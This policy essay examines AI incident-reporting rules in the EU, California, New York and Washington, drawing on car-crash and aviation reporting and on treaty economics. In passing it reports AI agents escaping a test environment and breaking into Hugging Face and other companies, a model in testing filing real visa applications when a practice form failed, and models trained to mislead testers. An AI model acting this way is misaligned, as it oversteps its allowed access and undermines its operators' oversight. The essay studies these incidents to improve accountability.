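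Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies in such cases. It generally exempts testing and development before a model's release, so an escape from a test environment is hard to classify. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. There has already been a dispute over another incident, which involved RubyGems, a service that distributes free software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI did not formally report it, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

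GovAI says that limited, voluntary investigations after the breach identified specific changes that would make AI systems safer, but left important questions open. It says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents broke into, and developers' own announcements, and it treats this as a sign of gaps in the reporting laws.

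### Proposals to fill the gaps

GovAI makes seven recommendations that cover every step from detecting an incident to learning from it. To help with detection, developers would have to keep specified data, and actions could be traced more reliably to the agent responsible. The law would cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Trial safe harbours would encourage early reports by protecting companies that report promptly and honestly. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events, including near misses. Developers would then have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

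Covering tests and internal use matters most for breaches like the one at Hugging Face. The earlier paper *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposed a mandatory system for incidents that happen after a model is deployed. That system might have missed this breach, since the agents were still in a test.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to California's SB 53. It presents the law as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to be confident about stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. But the report also says that California must get enough information about serious incidents and decide how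 to sort the reports it receives. If the reporting threshold is so high that almost nobody reports, SB 53 can't provide much of that evidence.

California may soon change the law. On 18 November 2026, a state report recommended more incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to act on most of these recommendations.

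### Washington's demand for disclosure

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model couldn't load a practice copy of the form, so it found the real one on the department's website. The department processed none of the applications.

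According to Hoefer, the task force chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building the reporting system. Developers agreed to deadlines with the task force on 3 December, but none concerned incident reports. A company that ignores a task force's demand doesn't owe a fine unless a statute or contract provides for one.

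The voluntary guidance is still better designed than the state laws in some respects. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. This definition seems to cover both the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach. It excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, which call for different repairs. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that developers keep records that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A legislature could make much of this mandatory without inventing new definitions.

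### When a duty to report discourages looking

A developer can avoid reporting an incident by never finding it. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme, 2016) models a related problem with laws that require companies to report computer security breaches. Companies in the model gain little from reporting, so a regulator audits them and penalises those with unreported breaches. But the regulator can't tell from an audit whether a company hid a breach or didn't know about it. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much reports help other companies, Laube and Böhme find that it may be difficult to set a penalty that leaves society better off.

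A penalty can also discourage monitoring, as a simplified example shows. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $1 million for each incident it finds, and finding the incident early saves the developer $2 million. Reporting the incident costs another $3 million in legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers. If the developer doesn't report it, an auditor has a one-in-five chance of uncovering it. The table shows the developer's expected gain or loss.

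| Rule | Doesn't look | Looks but stays silent | Looks and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $0 | +$1 million | −$2 million |
| $1 million penalty for known, unreported incidents | $0 | +$0.8 million | −$2 million |
| $20 million penalty for known, unreported incidents | $0 | −$3 million | −$2 million |
| $20 million penalty for any unreported incident | −$4 million | −$3 million | −$2 million |

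If the penalty for not reporting an incident is $1 million, the most that California can impose, the developer looks for incidents and fixes the problems privately, but doesn't report them. Raising the penalty to $20 million makes matters worse, because the developer stops looking and the public loses the benefit of even those private fixes. The developer looks and reports only if the regulator also penalises it for incidents it didn't know about.

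Penalising developers for incidents they failed to detect would also penalise careful ones. If even good monitoring misses one incident in five, a developer that reports everything it finds would still expect to pay $800,000 in penalties for every incident that occurs. More frequent audits would help by allowing a smaller penalty. If auditors uncover one unreported incident in five, the penalty must exceed $15 million to make reporting a known incident better for the developer than hiding it, but $7.5 million is enough if they uncover two in five.

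SB 53 has neither large penalties nor regular audits. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, says that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These sources may deter developers more than my example suggests, since a developer caught hiding an incident could lose far more in reputation than in fines. SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of such incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, and they may know about violations that an auditor would miss.

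It would probably be better to require developers to look for incidents. If developers must log what their agents do and keep the logs, a regulator can penalise a company for having no records without having to prove what it knew. SB 53 goes a small way towards this by making large developers publish and follow a plan for identifying incidents, though they largely decide what the plan contains.

### What happened when carmakers had to report

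American carmakers have had a similar duty since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. A company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Fines could reach about $23,000 a day.

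The agency published its first results a year later:

| Type of system | Crashes reported in roughly the first ten months | Company with the most reports |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | 392 | Tesla, 273 |
| Automated driving | 130 | Waymo, 62 |

These numbers don't show that Tesla's cars were the most dangerous. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also lacked figures on how far the cars had driven, and warned against using the counts to compare companies. A developer that monitors its AI agents closely could similarly look worse because it detects more incidents, which gives it another reason to monitor them less. An authority that publishes incident counts should therefore also publish how each developer detects incidents and how much people use its models.

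Companies didn't always comply fully. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection.

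In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order to give companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a car needed towing, and of automated-driving crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage and met no other reporting criterion. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also exclude some minor crashes that might have warned of more serious ones.

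Rival companies can read the published reports, so the order does more to share data among competitors than any of the three AI laws. But carmakers can ask NHTSA to withhold confidential business information, and for years Tesla's reports appeared without any description of how the crashes happened. Another carmaker could learn from them that a Tesla had crashed, but little about why. For AI, a mandatory field for the cause of each incident would be more useful than a long list of incident dates.

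### What pilots get for reporting

Aviation has a voluntary system that attracts far more reports. In December 1974, a TWA crew descended too early and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. A duty to share AI near misses is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

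The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, issues warnings, and puts the reports in a public database. The programme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. So the FAA waives punishment mainly where the industry would learn more from a report than from a penalty.

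Pilots have a strong reason to want dangers fixed, whether or not anyone offers them protection, because they may die from their own mistakes. An AI developer's shareholders don't face that risk. There are also thousands of pilots, so an unnamed report is fairly anonymous, whereas anyone could guess which of five or six frontier developers had suffered a well-publicised breach. The aviation system would probably transfer best to individual engineers, who could report a near miss to a neutral body without identifying themselves or going to the attorney general.

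Neither example is a complete model. A voluntary system can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. A mandatory system tends to collect the events that companies couldn't have hidden. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied reporting systems in other sectors and recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Cal OES already offers a confidential portal to both developers and the public through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the portal is for the serious incidents that SB 53 covers, so there is still no obvious place to report near misses.

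### How much protection should a report earn?

A safe harbour makes honest reporting less risky for developers. Suppose that, in the monitoring example, it cut the cost of reporting from $3 million to $500,000. A developer that monitored and reported would then gain $500,000. If concealment carried a $3 million penalty, New York's maximum for a repeat violation, a developer that monitored and stayed silent would gain only $400,000. The developer would therefore report, and the state wouldn't need to punish developers for not knowing about incidents.

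But a safe harbour can mean several things, and some cost the public more than others:

| Protection | What the developer gains | What others may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep the report confidential | Less bad publicity and fewer leaked secrets | Users may not hear of a danger |
| The regulator waives its penalty | Less fear of admitting a violation | Some deterrence |
| Courts can't use the report as evidence | Less help for people who sue | Victims must find other evidence |
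| Nobody can sue over the incident | The most protection | Victims lose compensation |

The last of these would go too far, because a company whose AI agents had broken into a hospital's computer systems could escape all liability by reporting the incident. A rule that keeps the report out of court but leaves the underlying facts available is easier to defend, and American transport law has a similar rule. In a lawsuit over a plane crash, neither side may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, but both can use the same wreckage and flight data. Investigators can then explain a crash frankly without deciding who should pay for it.

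Incident reports also can't stay confidential forever if other developers are to learn from them. California and New York exempt these reports from their public-records laws. That is reasonable while attackers could still exploit the flaw a report describes, but much less so a year after the flaw is fixed. A law could require the authority to send other developers a technical warning within days, with the company's name and secrets removed, and to publish a fuller account once the danger has passed. Limiting the public account to facts would also help legally, since forced opinions are more open to free-speech challenges.

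### Too many reports

If legislators respond to the Hugging Face breach by requiring developers to report every odd action by an AI agent, officials may get more reports than they can read. American banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, and most of the reports probably described nothing illegal. The economist Előd Takáts showed in 2011 that if banks face excessive penalties for missing a criminal and none for false alarms, they do best to report nearly everyone. The government then can't tell which reports the banks take seriously.

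The same could happen with near misses, because an AI agent might try something forbidden thousands of times a day and be stopped by a filter each time. A count of those attempts is useful, but an engineer shouldn't have to write up each one. NHTSA's order is a workable compromise. It requires companies to report serious crashes quickly and lets them report less serious automated-driving crashes monthly. For AI, the law could require a prompt, detailed report when an agent gets past its last safeguard and a monthly count when an earlier safeguard stops it. Developers could still keep some problems from being classed as serious by how they choose their safeguards.

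The office that receives incident reports also needs enough staff to read them. Requiring developers to report near misses would be a poor use of their time if that office had three employees. New York's power to charge large developers for its office's costs may therefore matter more than its short reporting deadline.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Laws that cover only frontier models leave out many AI agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that an agent's independence, its tools and where people use it are better guides to risk than the computing power used to train its model. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. A law that covers only models trained with more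 than 10²⁶ operations might not apply to an outbreak of such a worm, even if the outbreak did more damage than the Hugging Face breach.

The California and New York laws also leave a gap among the developers they cover. Every developer of a frontier model has to report serious incidents, but neither law penalizes those with revenue of $500 million or less for failing to do so. A new company with a very capable model and few customers therefore has little to fear from not reporting. Exempting it from expensive audits may be sensible, but reporting a serious incident costs little compared with training such a model, and the penalty could be proportional to the company's revenue.

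Open-weight developers see little of how people use their models, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the other companies involved in deploying AI. If a hotel chain runs a booking agent on a downloaded model and the agent starts deleting customers' records, the chain will know first. It could file a short report naming the model, and the authority could tell the model's developer and anyone else who uses the model. This would also keep open models from looking safe in the incident records just because their developers had nothing to report.

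The hotel chain will share incident data only if reporting is easy. A two-page form that a manager can complete in an hour seems reasonable for a business that uses AI but doesn't develop it. The authority could then pay for an investigation if several reports describe the same failure. Requiring every such business to analyse an agent's behaviour would be expensive and mostly useless, since few have anyone who could do it. Matias and Zhang warn that even specialists lack reliable ways to investigate some models, because training can give a model incentives to mislead its testers.

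## What can be required when developers are in different countries?

A government can require its own developers to contribute to shared safety goods, and it can set conditions for foreign developers that sell in its market. It generally can't require another government to impose such rules, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

A treaty can still compel companies. If the United States and China both agreed to make their developers report near misses, an American developer that opposed the treaty would have to report anyway. But if China refused to join, China itself would be the free rider, because its developers could read whatever the others published without having to report anything themselves.

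States also have weaker ways to enforce a deal than companies do. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains in a study of environmental treaties that a state can take a treaty dispute to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the other state to defend itself or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members prefer staying in to leaving.

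### Why treaties stay small when they would help most

Barrett (1994) used two models to show that self-enforcing environmental treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. FAO works through one of the models using an example of ten identical countries that can reduce pollution. Every country benefits from the total reduction, and each further reduction costs more than the last. Treaty members do what is best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

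| Treaty members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | None | 200,000 |

A country in a four-member treaty gets 5,600, but it would get 6,200 if it left and the other three carried on. In a three-member treaty, each country gets 4,600 and would get the same by leaving, so the largest treaty that can last has three members. It achieves about 12 percent of the gain that all ten countries could have had.

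The only punishment for a country that leaves a treaty is that the remaining members cut their own efforts. In units of 400, a country that leaves a treaty of k countries loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. The two are equal when k is 3. In a treaty of ten, the leaver loses 18 units and saves 49.5.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simpler game to show why fewer countries can sustain full cooperation when they have more to gain from it. Suppose six countries can each put $100 million into a joint testing programme, and consider two versions with different benefits:

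| Benefit to every country from each contribution | Gain per country if all six pay | Gain to each of the other five if one leaves and they carry on |
|---|---|---|
| $18 million | $8 million | −$10 million |
| $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |

In the less valuable programme, the other five would stop paying if one country left. Each country knows this, so all six stay. In the more valuable programme, the other five would keep paying, and the country that left would gain $250 million instead of $200 million. The five could threaten to stop, but the country thinking of leaving wouldn't believe them.

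Suppose a contribution costs a country c and brings b to each of N countries. The other countries' threat to stop contributing if one country does is credible only when b(N − 1) ≤ c. Full cooperation then leaves each country at most b better off than if none contributed. Barrett also finds that a strong norm of keeping promises wouldn't solve the problem, because a country that never signs a treaty has made no promise.

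These models assume identical countries. Later economists have found that large, valuable treaties can survive under some conditions, such as when countries differ and can compensate each other. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading frontier AI developers. In FAO's model, two countries that share a resource only with each other both sign. The main obstacles to a US-China deal are probably distrust and the difficulty of checking compliance, rather than the number of parties.

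### Ways to bind states without asking each time

States can agree in advance to let a majority tighten a treaty. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members change how much and how soon they must cut production and use of chemicals the treaty already controls. They can also revise the official figures for how much damage each chemical does. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, normally six months after official notice.

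Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 richer ones voted. A proposal backed by all 110 developing countries and 15 richer ones would have far more than two thirds of the votes, but would fail because most richer countries opposed it. A similar rule for AI could require a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without.

The members adopted such adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty would only have halved the use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 brought in a near-total ban for richer countries from 1996. The members seem to have reached consensus each time, so the voting rule may have worked mainly by discouraging holdouts.

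This power has limits. Every member accepted the voting rule when it joined, and can withdraw after giving notice. Covering a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members added hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer, by amendment in 2016. Under a similar AI treaty, members could vote to lower the threshold for reporting an incident, but would probably need a new agreement to introduce a levy.

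The protocol has also given states strong reasons to join. Birmpili (2018) reports in *Montreal Protocol at 30* that by 2018 it had 197 parties and its fund had given developing countries more than $3.8 billion. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out. Barrett considers these restrictions crucial and notes that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had nothing similar to deter free riders.

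Some international rules apply to a state unless it opts out. Amendments to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind each member that doesn't reject them by a deadline. This brings in governments that are slow or indifferent, but a government that objects can still refuse, as the United States did in July 2025 when it rejected the 2024 amendments. An opt-out rule could suit a standard form for AI incident reports, which few governments would bother to reject.

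The UN Security Council can go further and bind all UN members, including those that object. In April 2004, its *Resolution 1540* (2004) ordered every state not to help terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against it. The Council's fifteen members approved the resolution unanimously, and it also bound the UN's other 176 members, which had no vote. Pakistan told the Council that it shared the resolution's central aim, but it and several other states had objected to the Council acting as a world legislature. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this route was quicker than negotiating a treaty, but that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether states carried it out.

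A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, the two countries with most of the frontier developers. The Council also has to determine that there is a threat to international peace. It could perhaps order all states to outlaw the use of AI to build biological weapons, but it couldn't make the United States or China share test results, because either could veto the order.

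### Should a state's refusal count?

*Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) argues that international lawyers give state consent too much weight. If any state can refuse a new rule, only changes that benefit every affected state survive, so even a rule that would greatly help most of the world can fail. Guzman also doubts that consent ensures compliance. Many developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property only because joining required it, and compliance has been a major problem. Even a rule that states often break, such as the ban on war crimes, can still prevent some harm.

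As a modest remedy, Guzman proposes that states give more weight to non-binding standards from international organisations and to the rulings of international tribunals, even when they haven't consented to them. For AI, an international body could publish a standard for testing models and report which countries' developers meet it. States could ignore the standard but would have to explain why.

Matthew Lister argues in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (2011) that for much of international law, states' actual consent is both possible and an appropriate source of legitimacy, though he accepts that some basic prohibitions, such as the one on genocide, bind states whether they agree or not. One of his reasons is that cooperation between states differs from cooperation within one. Citizens usually share courts and a legislature they can vote out. A small country outvoted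 on an AI treaty would have no such remedy, and its government might suspect that the rules protected American or Chinese companies.

Lister's argument seems stronger for duties to hand over money or secrets than for a duty to warn. If a government learns that a model can disable hospitals in other countries, its refusal to join a treaty is a poor excuse for not warning them. Consent also matters in practice, because inspectors can't test an unreleased model in a country that won't let them in.

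Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, looked at antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether international law was moving away from consent. He found that the law still mostly depended on consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral measures, often with powerful states in charge. Requiring consent for treaties may therefore protect weaker states less than it seems to.

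### Conditions on access to a market

The EU's AI Act is one of these unilateral measures. It covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Foreign developers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU, though some open-source developers are exempt. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall its model.

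How much a law like this can demand depends on how much the market is worth to the developer. A developer that expected to earn $2 billion a year in Europe would probably accept safety duties costing $200 million, but one that expected to earn $50 million would do better to leave. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. A developer that doesn't sell in the market has no revenue there to lose.

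A tariff could put pressure on that developer's government instead. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. He simulated whether 15 regions would join such a group. Without a tariff, the only stable agreements did very little to cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough for every region to join. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent or more achieved over 90 percent of the possible gain. At $100, none of the tariffs he tested, which went up to 10 percent, got every region to join.

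An AI safety club would similarly find it easier to enforce cheap duties, such as incident reports, than expensive ones, such as delaying new models. The EU imports more than €500 billion of goods a year from China, so a 2 percent tariff would come to over €10 billion, far more than Chinese developers would spend on writing incident reports. But European buyers would pay part of the tariff, and China could retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that countries would first change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. A tariff would also punish Chinese carmakers for a decision by an AI company or its government, which is hard to justify unless the danger is serious.

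### Chinese developers and open-weight models

China's government already has considerable power over its own developers. Companies must pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. Since November 2025, some operators have had as little as one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The Chinese government could use similar powers to make developers contribute to shared safety goods, but other governments can't force it to share the results.

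Open-weight models are harder to control, even for the government of the country where the developer is based. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had said it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but by then anyone could download its R1 model. Microsoft was offering R1 to its customers, and the American company Perplexity soon released a version retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Other people could similarly retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

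Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability. If a closed model could help someone design a dangerous virus in January, a model that anyone can download might be able to do so between April and the following January. Rules that cover only closed American models could therefore delay access to dangerous abilities, but perhaps by less than a year.

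| Shared good | What other governments can get without the home government's help | What they would still need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled red-teaming | Tests of downloaded models | Tests before release |
| Open safety tools | A levy on local companies that sell access to the model | Payments from a developer with no local business |
| Incident data | Reports from local businesses that use the model | Records of the developer's own tests and internal use |

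Outsiders' tests of a downloaded model can help other developers and the model's next version, but they come too late to stop the first release. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model before release, including by deliberately retraining it to cause harm. They also recommend removing dangerous material from its training data, because this is currently the hardest safeguard to undo.

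Governments may not need foreign developers to pay for open tools. If a Chinese developer uses an American content filter for free, its models become safer for Americans too. Red-teaming findings are more sensitive, so governments would probably have to limit exchanges to brief warnings about serious flaws and information about test methods.

### What states agreed in 2025 and 2026

Recent international agreements on AI safety have mostly been voluntary. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, even though the statement wouldn't have required them to share tests or incident reports. China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It included the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

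Governments have made more practical progress on testing and incident reports. In July 2025, members of an international network of government AI institutes reported on joint tests of AI agents in several languages. The United States helped found the network, but China isn't a member. In February 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for incident reports. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The format could make reports from different countries comparable, but it doesn't require any government to collect them.

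In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence but can't order anyone to provide it. A month later, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. That makes an early treaty with majority voting look unlikely.

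More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in May. They include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Its priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, shared filters for training data, and secure access to models for independent testers.

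Bengio and colleagues describe their paper as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", so it does not bind the contributors' employers or governments. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.
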